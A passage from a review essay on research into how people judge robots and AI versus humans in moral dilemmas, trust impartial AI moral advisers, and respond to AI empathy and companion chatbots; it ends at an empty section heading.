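Participants also rated how trustworthy, reliable, intelligent and well liked the agent seemed, and they rated the man above all the machines. In the first experiment, they also rated agents who switched the train above those who did not, even when the agent was the man and they blamed him more for switching it. This fits Bostyn and colleagues' argument that people trust those they agree with, since most people approve of switching the train.

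### Japan, and the United States a decade later

Komatsu and colleagues asked whether the asymmetry is specific to Americans. They expected people in Japan to be more willing to treat robots as moral agents, because many writers have claimed that the Japanese see robots as somewhat humanlike helpers. In their first experiment, 503 Japanese participants read a translation of the mine story. Of those who read about the robot, 16% rejected it as a target of moral judgment, compared with 32% in the American experiments that used drawings.

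In a second experiment, Komatsu and colleagues tested people in both countries at the same time. The norms people applied to robots differed in some ways between the countries, but people in both put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found this pattern, although its methods differed enough that the results are hard to compare.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, reused the mine scenario with 1,002 American adults, recruited in August 2025 to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They asked whether directing the train toward the single miner was permissible and whether it ought to happen, but did not ask about blame. They added two versions that mentioned the company's engineers, who had programmed the robot.

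| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the sacrifice equally permissible for the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people thought that the robot should make the sacrifice, but the gap of 5.6 points could be due to chance, though it is also compatible with a true gap of up to about 13 points. The questions mentioned the single miner, which may have made a difference harder to find, because similar wording had removed the asymmetry in blame.

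Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot's sacrifice by about 10 percentage points, even though the other participants could have worked out that the robot had engineers. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers have time to think and decide in advance, while a repairman has only seconds. If people forget about the programmers unless someone mentions them, they may be judging "the robot" as if it had formed its own views and nobody had designed it.

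Chen and Xie also review earlier research, including a 2025 paper by Malle and colleagues. In their account, people mostly expect the same of humans and robots when the death is a side effect of saving others, as it is in the mine dilemma. People still blame the two differently, because they make sympathetic allowances for a human but not for a robot. The experiments described here fit this account. The asymmetry in blame has appeared in two countries and in most of the tests, but its size is uncertain and a change of wording can remove it. The claim that people permit robots to do what they forbid humans to do is less well supported, at least for this dilemma.

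### Objections to machines deciding at all

Some people may object more to a machine making a choice at all than to what it chooses. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, tested this in nine studies of driving, parole, medicine and war. In the first, 242 people read that a new car model would sometimes face life-and-death decisions. Some read that a human driver would make these decisions, and others that an autonomous computer program would. Asked how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the human driver an average rating of 4.33 and the program 2.80 ($d$ = 1.60).

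This effect is far larger than almost any in the research on impartial helpers. In later studies, the aversion remained even when participants read that the decision had turned out well, so they weren't simply assuming that the program would make bad decisions. Participants accepted the machine more readily when it was limited to giving advice. Stressing its expertise also helped, but only when the stories made its advantage over humans especially obvious.

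Bigman and Gray's results are consistent with the asymmetry. Someone may want no robot near the switch and also think that a robot already there should save the four miners. Similarly, most people think a fourteen-year-old should not drive, but they still want one who is already driving to brake for pedestrians.

People who object to machines in general can also blame them more whatever they choose. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) reports three experiments by researchers at Wuhan and Tsinghua universities, with about 625 students. In the first, participants judged either a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" in the switch version of the trolley problem. They blamed the program more than the worker (44.0 points out of 100, compared with 31.6) and rated its behaviour as less moral (53.1 against 61.7). Whether the trolley was switched made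 no detectable difference to these ratings, for the program or for the worker.

The second experiment used the footbridge case and found the reverse. Participants gave more blame for pushing the man than for leaving him alone (53.2 against 38.1), but whether a human or an AI program did the pushing made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the thought of someone shoving a man off a bridge is so upsetting that people stop caring who did it.

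In the third experiment, each student judged both cases. In the switch case, students judged the AI program's behaviour less permissible than the worker's, a difference that had not appeared in the first experiment. The extra blame for the program found in the first experiment did not clearly reappear. Participants in both experiments judged the program more harshly than the worker in the switch case, but on different measures, so these experiments are weak evidence that people generally blame AI more.

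### Saving the fisherman

In the mine dilemma, the choice is between acting to save the most people and doing nothing, so a participant who blames the robot for leaving the train alone may be objecting to the four deaths or to its inaction in an emergency. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, avoided this problem by having the rescuer choose which of two people or groups to save, with no option of doing nothing. They ran eight experiments with 3,752 people in total and a web survey of about 19,000 more.

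Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in the water. The fisherman drifts away from the other two. A lifeguard, who is either a human or a robot, has time to rescue the fisherman or the motorboaters, but not all three. A rescuer who cares only about saving the most people will save the motorboaters, even though they caused the accident.

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults rated their approval of the decision from 1 to 7. They approved of the robot about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters ($d$ = 0.60). For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and could be due to chance. So participants held the robot to a stricter standard than the human, but that standard was not to save as many people as possible.

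In experiments by Sundvall and colleagues, either a human-like body or a human-like mind seemed to be enough for people to judge a robot harshly for saving the motorboaters. In one experiment, a floating drone that merely followed its programming drew no special disapproval for saving them, while an android that could think for itself did. The next experiment gave the drone independent thought and took it away from the android, and people judged both harshly.

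That is nearly the opposite of what Malle and Scheutz found, since people in their experiments judged the human-looking robot more like a man. The two sets of experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why their results differ. One set used drawings and asked about blame, and the other used verbal descriptions and asked about approval.

When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty, participants preferred the rescuer to save the larger number. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever moral standard is most obvious in the situation, and judge them more harshly than humans mainly for making the worst choice available. One of their experiments doesn't quite fit this conclusion. It had only one motorboater, so there was no reason to save him over the fisherman, and participants strongly preferred the rescuer to save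 the fisherman. But they were not clearly stricter with the robots than with the human.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies asking participants different questions. Bigman and Gray asked who should make a decision, Chen and Xie asked which decision was right, and Malle and colleagues also asked how much blame the agent deserved. A person could consistently oppose letting a robot decide, be neutral about its decision, and judge it leniently when assigning blame.

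Judgments also depend on the alternative to saving more people, which in the mine was doing nothing. People easily understand a man who freezes in front of a switch, and most of us suspect we would do the same, but they wonder what a robot is for if it does nothing. This difference may explain more of the asymmetry in the mine than any wish for robots to be utilitarian. The rescue experiments, in which doing nothing was not an option, only partly support this reading. Participants preferred the robot to save the fisherman over the two people who had caused the accident, but when everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty, they preferred the rescuer to save the larger number.

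How the machine was described probably explains some of the rest. Neither the "artificial intelligence program" in the Wuhan experiments nor the stationary AI in the American experiments produced the asymmetry. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had a picture of robots from films but none of an "AI", and so fell back on the standards they use for humans. That was in 2016, and many people have since used AI systems regularly, so their picture of AI may now be quite different.

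Dilemmas differ from mistakes because somebody is harmed whatever the agent does, whereas a competent driver is supposed to avoid accidents. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across situations of different difficulty. People may think that a machine has no excuse for an error. Yet Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such gap in studies with 628 people about driving, medicine and military decisions. Breaking a norm increased blame by the same amount for humans and machines. When participants gave one agent more blame, they gave the other less. They were judging a human and a machine in the same incident, which may have encouraged them to apply one standard to both.

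### What people think machines lack

The most familiar explanation for the aversion is that machines have no feelings. Bigman and Gray distinguish experience, the ability to feel things such as pain and fear, from agency, the ability to think, plan and act. Their participants thought machines did not fully have either, and these beliefs statistically accounted for part of the aversion.

A robot's lack of feeling could also help explain why people's blame for it depends so little on its choice. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett concluded that people value someone's strong feeling that killing is wrong. When the repairman doesn't switch the train, observers can attribute this to horror at killing a man and forgive him, but they can't easily do the same for a robot. When the robot does switch the train, the act doesn't suggest that it is unusually cold, because it had no horror to overcome and people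 already assumed it was cold.

But experiments that made machines seem more capable of feeling do not support this explanation. The change did not reduce the aversion in Bigman and Gray's research, and *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) also found that it made no difference in an experiment with 625 people in Britain. Participants read about Alice, who was either a human or a machine with high or low levels of agency and experience, and judged her part in nine incidents, such as a car accident and a case of plagiarism.

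Zhang and colleagues modelled how wrong an act seemed ($W$) from how harmful ($H$) and how intentional ($I$) participants thought it was:

$$W = b_1H + b_2I + b_3HI$$

The effect of additional harm on wrongness is then $b_1 + b_3I$, where $I$ runs from 0 for a pure accident to 1 for a fully intended act. This effect was $0.334 + 0.158I$ for machines and $0.204 + 0.226I$ for humans, so harm in an accident counted about 60% more against a machine than against a human. For a fully intended act, the effect was 0.49 for machines and 0.43 for humans, and the two were nearly equal when the analysis allowed for differences between individual participants. Intention counted more against humans than against machines.

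When Alice the machine had more agency, participants judged her more as they judged a human, paying less attention to harm and more to intention. Giving her more experience had no such effect. This is the best evidence that agency explains the difference in how people judge humans and machines, but it applies mainly to incidents in which someone did harm. Choosing to help five strangers instead of a friend is intentional, and the difference between humans and machines was small for intentional acts. The rescue experiments also complicate the agency explanation, because people judged the drone more harshly when it thought independently.

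### Built to calculate

People may forgive a robot for sacrificing one miner to save others because they expect machines to make that kind of calculation. Malle and Scheutz suggest that the picture of a mechanical robot brings to mind something rational and "utilitarian" that does not worry about guilt or its reputation.

The idea that people see machines as calculators of the greatest good would explain the leniency toward robots that switch the train, but not the preference for saving the fisherman. It also fits badly with a finding by Kneer and Viehoff (2025), as described by Chen and Xie. When a scarce resource has to be shared out, people are more likely to say that an AI system should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than that a human should. The idea predicts the opposite.

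Alternatively, people may expect machines to follow rules and excuse them less readily when they break one. The rule would depend on the story: save lives in the mine, protect the innocent at sea, and share fairly when there is not enough for everyone. A human who breaks one of these rules may have panicked or felt sorry for somebody, and observers can imagine doing the same. This explains more of the results than the idea of a calculating machine, but it does not explain why people judge the robot that kills a miner leniently.

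Research on military decisions gives some support to the idea of excuses. Malle and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge a pilot or an AI system that had been ordered to launch a missile strike that might kill bystanders. As Sundvall and colleagues describe the results, people blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for both. They also blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying. People may have excused the pilot, but not the AI, for obeying because they understood the pressure on a pilot to follow orders. Since they were more lenient toward the AI when it refused to attack, treating machines differently need not mean preferring them to sacrifice people.

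### Machines without relatives

People may also think that a robot has no relationships that could excuse partiality. John owes something to his long-lost cousin because they are related, and a repair robot has no relatives. If passing over a relative is wrong because of such special obligations, a robot does not neglect anyone by treating everyone alike.

Komatsu and colleagues used a related idea to predict how Japanese participants would judge the mine story. Earlier research had found people in Japan somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person for many, possibly because they tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives. That reason would not apply to a robot, so the researchers expected Japanese participants to be more willing to let a robot than a human make the sacrifice. But comparing two countries gives at best indirect evidence about relationships,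 because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways.

None of the experiments described here tests the idea directly, because the person in danger is never the agent's relative or friend. The experiments involve killing one person to save others, choosing between strangers in the water, or causing an accident. In most people, attitudes to instrumental harm and impartial beneficence are almost unrelated, so we cannot assume that someone who would let a robot redirect a train would also let it put strangers before the family it works for.

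The closest thing to evidence concerns self-driving cars. Bigman and Gray cite work by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), who found that people want these cars to save as many lives as possible, but want a car they are riding in to save them. This resembles the difference between choosing a president and choosing a friend. Passengers want the car to favor them, but they have no reason to think it is fond of them. They may want this because they feel a car owes something to the people inside it, or simply because they want to live.

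An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a robot the kind of choice that John faced. Suppose Bella needs help moving furniture into her flat, and five strangers down the hall need help with theirs. Some participants would read that her brother helps the strangers instead, and others that her own household robot does. If people mainly object to a lack of affection, they should think much less of the brother but hardly any less of the robot, because they never expected it to love her. If they object to a broken duty, their opinion of the robot could fall as much as their opinion of the brother, provided they think the robot owes Bella its help. A third group could read about a robot that belongs to the whole building. People might then think it unfair if the robot helped Bella first, since she would be one of many residents.

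## Trust in AI advisers that recommend impartial choices

People already ask chatbots for moral advice. Researchers call an AI system built to give such advice an artificial moral advisor. Supporters say it would be available at any hour and free of the emotional ties that bias human advice. But people value those ties in a friend, so they may not want advice from a system that lacks them.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, compared people's trust in human and AI advisers who gave identical advice. They ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. Study 2 is the most relevant here because some of its advisers recommended putting strangers first.

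### The lonely mother and the guide dog

The 1,030 participants in Study 2 each read one impartiality dilemma and one harm dilemma. In one impartiality dilemma, Janet again chooses between volunteering to build houses and keeping her lonely mother company, this time for a week. In the other, Simon can give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. One harm dilemma is about smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with it, and the other is about crashing into a motorcyclist to prevent a deadly pile-up.

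Participants gave their own opinion before they saw any advice. An adviser then recommended either the utilitarian option, for "the greater good", or the non-utilitarian option, citing a duty to people close by or a duty not to kill. Half the participants read that their advisers were human experts, and half that they were AI systems. Each participant saw two advisers of the same kind, so nobody directly compared a human with an AI.

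| Participants' own opinion | Helping more strangers | Harming one person to save more |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the utilitarian option | 22% | 45% |
| Favoured the other option | 67% | 47% |
| Unsure | 11% | 7% |

Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones. They also trusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice less than those who did not, and by a similar amount in both kinds of dilemma. The test results imply a $d$ of about 0.3 to 0.4 for the first gap and 0.4 to 0.5 for the second. Participants were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice than for following a human's.

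These gaps are modest. Participants in the adviser studies tended to rate even the AI above the midpoint for trustworthiness. People objected far more strongly in Bigman and Gray's research, where the machine made the decision itself.

In Study 2, an AI adviser that favoured the greater good lost trust both for being an AI and for its advice, with no detectable extra loss from the combination. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary on the project's website, states that people distrust AI advisers particularly when their advice is utilitarian. The Study 2 figures don't support this if it means that utilitarian advice reduces trust in AI advisers more than in human ones.

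### Allowing for agreement

Two-thirds of participants thought that Janet should stay with her mother or that Simon should help the child at the school, so they may have trusted the impartial adviser less simply because they disagreed with its advice. Myers and Everett therefore scored each participant's agreement with the advice from −3 to 3. Someone certain that Janet should stay at home would score 3 if the adviser recommended staying and −3 if it recommended building houses.

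Leaving out some details, the adjustment splits the trust gap into two parts:

$$\text{total gap} = b_1 + b_2 \times (\text{gap in average agreement})$$

Here $b_2$ is how much trust rises with agreement, and $b_1$ is the gap that would remain if participants agreed equally with both kinds of advice.

In the impartiality dilemmas, participants' average agreement was about −1 with impartial advice and +1 with partial advice. This 2-point gap is about one standard deviation. Since the estimate of $b_2$ was 0.49, disagreement alone would lower trust in the impartial adviser by about half a standard deviation, which is roughly the whole penalty. In the harm dilemmas, opinion was almost evenly divided, and a similar calculation gives a drop of only about 0.2 standard deviations.

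The published analysis is consistent with this rough calculation. After the adjustment, Myers and Everett report no significant difference in trust between advisers who recommended the impartial option and those who recommended the partial one. Their table lists an $F$ of 74.49 and a $p$ of 0.861 for this test, which can't both be right. The estimate of −0.03 is consistent with the $p$-value. Advisers who recommended harm still lost trust, and human advisers lost more than AI ones.

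This last difference might have the same cause as people's tendency to blame robots less than humans for sacrificing someone. But the evidence for the difference is only moderate ($p$ = 0.019), and Study 1, which tested 1,008 people on harm dilemmas only, did not find it. In that study, 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect of saving others, but their trust in advisers who recommended it was lower than that level of agreement would predict.

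### Why the adjustment may remove too much

Because the analysis adjusts for disagreement with the advice, it could miss an objection to impartial advisers as such. Similarly, if rain makes people late by slowing the traffic, an analysis that adjusts for traffic will find that rain makes no difference. Suppose Bella believes that daughters owe their mothers care, and she distrusts any adviser who thinks otherwise. Her belief also makes her disagree with the advice about Janet. The analysis would attribute her distrust to disagreement, although she objects to the adviser's impartiality.

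The adjusted result estimates how much people would trust an impartial adviser if they agreed with it as much as with a partial one, but most participants agreed with the impartial adviser less. Myers and Everett planned to focus on the unadjusted result because a widely available adviser would not know each user's opinion in advance. An adviser that knew a user's opinion and simply repeated it would also be of little use.

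There is still a good case that agreement is the main explanation. Agreement raised trust about as much for impartial advice as for partial advice, so participants who wanted Janet to build houses tended to trust the adviser who shared their view. If impartial advice seemed cold to everyone, these participants should have trusted that adviser less. The result also fits Bostyn and colleagues' finding that people trust partners who agree with them about a sacrifice.

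Myers and Everett had thought people might treat an adviser more like a political leader than like a friend. Impartial mayors in the pandemic experiments were rated as more trustworthy even after a similar adjustment, but impartial advisers were not. One possible reason is that the mayors were discussing public supplies, whereas the adviser was telling Janet how to treat her own mother. Simon's dilemma was less personal, since he owes the child at his son's school much less than Janet owes her mother, and participants favored the partial choice less strongly.

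### Expecting utilitarian advice from a machine

Participants in Study 2 also rated how surprising they found the advice. Non-utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from an AI than from a human, while utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from a human. In general, they trusted advisers less when the advice surprised them. This should have helped the AI when it gave utilitarian advice, though not enough to make up for people's dislike of that advice.

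After participants in the first two studies had considered the dilemmas, Myers and Everett asked whether they expected the adviser to share their view on a different moral problem. The more participants had agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again, but the more they had agreed with an AI, the less they expected to. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke.

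A participant might see an AI's agreement with her as a fluke for at least two reasons. She might expect AI advice to be erratic and to match her view only by chance, or she might expect the AI to be a committed utilitarian whose principles happened to suit her this time. The last two studies help to separate these explanations by comparing advisers who kept to one answer with advisers who changed their answers.

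In Study 3a, 189 people read what three unlabelled advisers thought about smothering the crying baby. The details then changed, from smothering by hand to using a pillow, or from saving five people to saving a hundred. Participants put the most trust in an adviser who always said no. But most participants opposed killing the baby even to save a hundred people, so they may not have thought the larger number was a good reason for an adviser to change its answer.

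Study 3b, with 377 people, used a case that divided opinion more evenly. In it, a man who has planted a bomb tells James that he will call off the explosion if James kills a random colleague. Myers and Everett also added an adviser who always said yes.

| Adviser | James saves 5 | Julie saves 5 | James saves about 1,000 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No | Highest |
| Always accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
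| Changes with the number saved | No | No | Yes | Middle |
| Changes with the person's sex | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

When participants learned afterwards that at least one adviser was an AI, 49% picked the one who always accepted the killing as the most likely AI. The adviser who always refused was most often picked as the human, by 38%. So people seem to expect AI to be rigidly utilitarian more than erratic. In Study 3a, where no adviser always accepted the killing, participants thought the erratic one was most likely to be an AI.

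Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisers more than those who change their minds, even for a good reason. Their results clearly support this only for the adviser who always refused to endorse killing. The adviser who always accepted the killing was also perfectly predictable, but participants did not clearly trust that adviser more than the one whose answer changed with the number saved, so predictability alone can't explain their trust. Both studies also dealt only with killing, so it remains unclear whether people would trust an AI more if it always favoured strangers than if it did so only when many strangers were in need.

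### Maximising and impartiality

People may expect machines to be utilitarian partly because of their experience with ordinary software. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* that a mapping service looks for the quickest route and a dating site for the most compatible partner. Each tries to maximise one result. In their first study, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than a human to make decisions this way.

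People don't mind algorithms that maximise outcomes when they want directions, but they object when a choice involves a morally relevant trade-off, meaning that someone may be harmed or lose resources, freedoms or rights. For example, a self-driving car may have to weigh its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians. Dietvorst and Bartels found that people were less willing to accept algorithms in areas they considered more morally relevant, and that they thought maximising was the wrong approach there.

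Dietvorst and Bartels suggest two objections to maximising. It pursues the same goal in every case, while people weigh things differently from one case to the next. It may also allow an act that people think is wrong, such as lying, if the act improves the result. Neither objection depends on the decision-maker being a machine, so human employees who maximise should meet the same resistance. In the last study, participants did object to employees trained to make moral trade-offs by maximising outcomes.

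However, an adviser can maximise without being impartial. A mapping service finds the quickest route for its own user, even if that sends more traffic past a school, and an assistant could likewise do everything possible for one person at everyone else's expense. An impartial adviser might follow a simple rule, such as first come, first served, instead of maximising. A dislike of maximising could therefore count against an adviser that compares how many people Janet could house, but not against every kind of impartial advice.

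People may also accept advice from an AI more easily than a decision made by one. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst and Bartels work, suggests that organisations consider giving a human the final say on decisions with a clear moral impact. Janet already has the final say, because she can ignore her adviser.

### Does a cleverer AI seem more moral?

Later experiments suggest that people's distrust of AI depends partly on how capable they think it is. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, asked British participants about a man called Tom and an AI called OmegaAI. In one experiment, 362 participants read that Tom or OmegaAI had very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough. The researchers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were, and did not say that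 those goals had improved.

Participants nevertheless thought that both had become more concerned with helping others, avoiding harm and being fair. The change was larger for the AI ($d$ = 1.07) than for Tom ($d$ = 0.56). Trust in the AI also rose sharply ($d$ = 1.05), while trust in Tom did not clearly change. Before the breakthrough, participants trusted Tom 1.8 points more than the AI on a 7-point scale. The published estimates imply that they trusted the two about equally afterwards.

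Some of the distrust of AI advisers might therefore fade if people came to think of AI as more intelligent. But in another of these experiments, people expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy ($d$ = 0.78) and more dangerous ($d$ = 0.46).

The fairness question was whether Tom or OmegaAI would care about being "unbiased and impartial", so its wording presented a kind of impartiality as a virtue. But it also mentioned equality and discrimination, and someone who wants an AI to treat job applicants alike may still want it to tell Janet to visit her mother.

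Myers and Everett warn that inferring good motives from intelligence is risky. A system may become better at predicting what people consider right without caring about it. Myers and Everett attribute the better moral behaviour of today's more capable models largely to deliberate safety training. If so, people could trust a clever AI because of its intelligence, even though it had missed the training that made other models behave well.

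### Advice written by a real language model

All these experiments measured opinions about AI, and people might act differently when they receive actual advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In a typical dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. The advice favoured either the selfish choice or the unselfish one.

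In the first study, 189 participants read this advice, labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read unselfish advice. The label had no detectable effect on this difference. But participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish.

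The second study, with 490 people, made the AI's faults much more obvious. Participants asked a chatbot their own questions and got either sensible advice or nonsense. The nonsense chatbot told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants thought this chatbot was worse, but when it then offered sensible-looking advice on the laptop or a used car, they changed their answers about as much as people who had talked to the sensible one.

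In the third study, 663 people received only selfish advice. A recommendation without reasons, lengthened by repeating the story, moved their answers about 7 points toward the selfish choice, and adding good reasons made no detectable difference. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that an underpriced laptop might feel unappreciated, moved their answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a chatbot's moral advice if it seems good enough, without weighing its reasons closely. However, the "good" reasons were fairly obvious, such as having another $100 to spend, and participants may have already thought of them.

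These results make it less clear what the lower trust ratings mean in practice. Someone who rates an AI adviser half a point below a human one may still follow its advice as often as the human's. But Landes and colleagues didn't test impartial advice. In the laptop story, the unselfish choice is to keep a promise to an uncle, which favours a relative over a stranger. So we can't tell from their result whether a chatbot could persuade Janet to leave her mother for a week.

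### Labels and manner

Labeling an adviser as AI seems to lower people's opinion of it more than their willingness to be persuaded by it. Landes and colleagues cite earlier work by Krügel and colleagues, in which advice about the footbridge case influenced people to a similar degree whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human. They also cite research by Dillion and colleagues, in which people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. So poor advice is unlikely to be the whole reason people distrust AI advisers.

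People dislike utilitarian advice about killing even when the adviser isn't labelled as an AI. In the studies of changeable advisers, participants rated trust before AI was mentioned and still preferred the adviser who always refused to kill. The effect of the AI label itself on trust is less clear, because comparing ChatGPT with a doctor of philosophy can't separate a penalty for being a machine from a bonus for having a PhD. A third group that read the advice without a label would help. The labelled result matters more for people using a chatbot directly, since they know they are talking to an AI. The unlabelled result is closer to what happens when a friend passes on a chatbot's suggestion without saying where it came from.

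The advisers' manner may matter too, but none of these experiments compared a warm style with a merely competent one. In their 2025 paper, Myers and Everett suggest that competence may count for more in an AI than in a human, and that warmth may not seem relevant. Their later research only partly supports this. On its own, moral understanding predicted trust more strongly for the AI than for Tom. But when they considered it together with the motivation to do good, only motivation was associated with higher trust.

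In a direct comparison, two groups would get the same recommendation, that Janet should go and build the houses. One adviser would say how many families would gain a home. The other would also acknowledge how lonely Janet's mother will be and how hard it is to leave her. People think better of someone who approves of a sacrifice after finding the decision difficult, so the second adviser might recover some trust. An AI might gain less than a human, because its regret would reassure Janet only if she thought it could feel regret.

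## What the findings predict for AI assistants that help on principle

The AI advisers in those experiments only told Janet what she ought to do. Many people who open a chatbot want it to do something for them, such as write a letter or fill in a form, which puts it in the position of Ruth or Daniel. A principle-driven assistant is one that explains its help by general rules or impartial aims rather than by attachment to the user. The research on human helpers suggests how users might react to four things an assistant could do.

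An AI assistant could say it helps because helping people does good overall, which is roughly Daniel's reason. Everett and colleagues' participants mostly thought impartial people were as moral as partial ones but would make worse friends. So this reason should do little to lower people's moral opinion of the assistant, but should make it less appealing, mainly as a companion.

An assistant that helps on principle could let the user see it weighing whether to help. Engeler and Raihani's helpers lost hardly any trust when they checked what they would give up by helping or how much good their help would do. The assistant should therefore lose little trust, unless users suspect that it is weighing the interests of the company that sells it.

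An AI assistant that helps on principle could protect outsiders at the user's expense. McManus et al. found that people judged helpers less favorably for leaving someone out, and even less favorably if the helper owed that person something.

Finally, an assistant could claim to care about the user. Frank argued that an emotion reassures a partner only if it is hard to fake, and a machine can say "I care about you" to anyone. The claim should therefore earn an assistant less trust than it would earn a person.

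| What the assistant does | Predicted reaction | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Explains its help by the general good | Same moral rating, lower rating as a companion | Untested |
| Visibly weighs whether to help | Slightly less trust | Untested, apart from one indirect result |
| Protects outsiders at the user's expense | Users trust it less and return less often; onlookers mind less | Partly tested |
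| Claims to care about the user | Less gain than a person gets from the same words | Tested for sympathetic messages, not for practical help |

### Sympathy from a machine

The claim to care has the most evidence because many people already use chatbots for comfort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults reported using AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

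Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people to test whether the source of comfort matters. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and read a reply, which was always written by an AI. Those who believed another participant had written the reply rated it as more empathic than those who believed an AI had ($d$ = 0.34), and they reported more of a shared sense of warmth and trust ($d$ = 0.43).

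*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), an unreviewed student project, repeated this experiment with 272 people and a newer AI model. The gap in empathy ratings was slightly larger than in the original ($d$ = 0.47), although both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average. The gap was small and uncertain for understanding, and larger for shared feeling and concern. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the penalty came mainly from replies that stressed emotional sharing and care. People seem more willing to believe that a machine understands them than that it cares about them.

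AI was rated above humans in a study with a different design. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed 556 people short accounts of someone's good or bad experience, each with one reply by a human and one by ChatGPT. Readers thought ChatGPT's replies were more compassionate, even when the humans were trained crisis-line volunteers. ChatGPT's lead over the volunteers was 0.83 points on a 5-point scale when the replies were unlabeled, and 0.38 when readers could see who had written each one.

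These results are compatible because Rubin and colleagues kept the source of the words the same and changed the label, while Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different words. AI seems to write better sympathetic messages than most people, but to lose some credit once readers know an AI wrote them. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, adds that people still tend to prefer human empathy, even if they have to wait for it.

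*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers an explanation close to Frank's. A friend's sympathy helps you judge how close you are and whether she will be there next time, but you learn much less from sympathy that takes no effort. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, reports experiments in which participants' perception of human effort strongly predicted their ratings of empathy, trust and support. If this is right, an assistant will find it hard to earn the same credit by working harder, because it doesn't give up anything it will miss, the way a brother gives up his afternoon when he spends three hours on hold to a clinic.

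People may also be reacting to a machine's claim to share their feelings because, if they think machines have no feelings, they will consider the claim false however the machine behaves later.

### Chatbots that claim a relationship

Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used an AI model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot for *CompanionSim*. In most of them, the chatbot did something people do with friends, such as validating the user's feelings or describing its own. They asked 628 Americans, and then 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria, to read some of the conversations and rate the chatbot.

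Readers liked the friendlier chatbots slightly less than plain ones and were slightly less willing to rely on them. On a 5-point scale, likability was an estimated 0.08 points lower in the first study and 0.04 points lower in the second. Women, older people and people who seldom used AI tended to react more strongly.

Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user, for instance by saying "my darling", were rated lower on every measure in both studies. This is an extreme way of claiming to care, because the instructions specified a romantic relationship. Claims to have emotions, which are closer to "I care about you", did not clearly lower ratings in the first study.

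The same study has the only indirect result on visible weighing. Chatbots that claimed to think or reason lost some trust, but they were claiming to have a mind and were not deciding whether to help anyone. Chatbots that reminded the user they were AI also lost some trust, so perhaps readers dislike a chatbot that talks about itself.

These readers were reading someone else's exchange, and people who have chosen an AI companion may judge differently. *Digital Companionship* (2025) surveyed users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app that people use as a friend or partner. Among Replika users, 27.7% believed that AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Someone who believes this has a reason to think a companion's affection is real. But most Replika users did not believe it, and the survey can't show whether having a companion leads people to this belief or whether those who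 already hold it are more likely to seek one out.

### Taking the user's side

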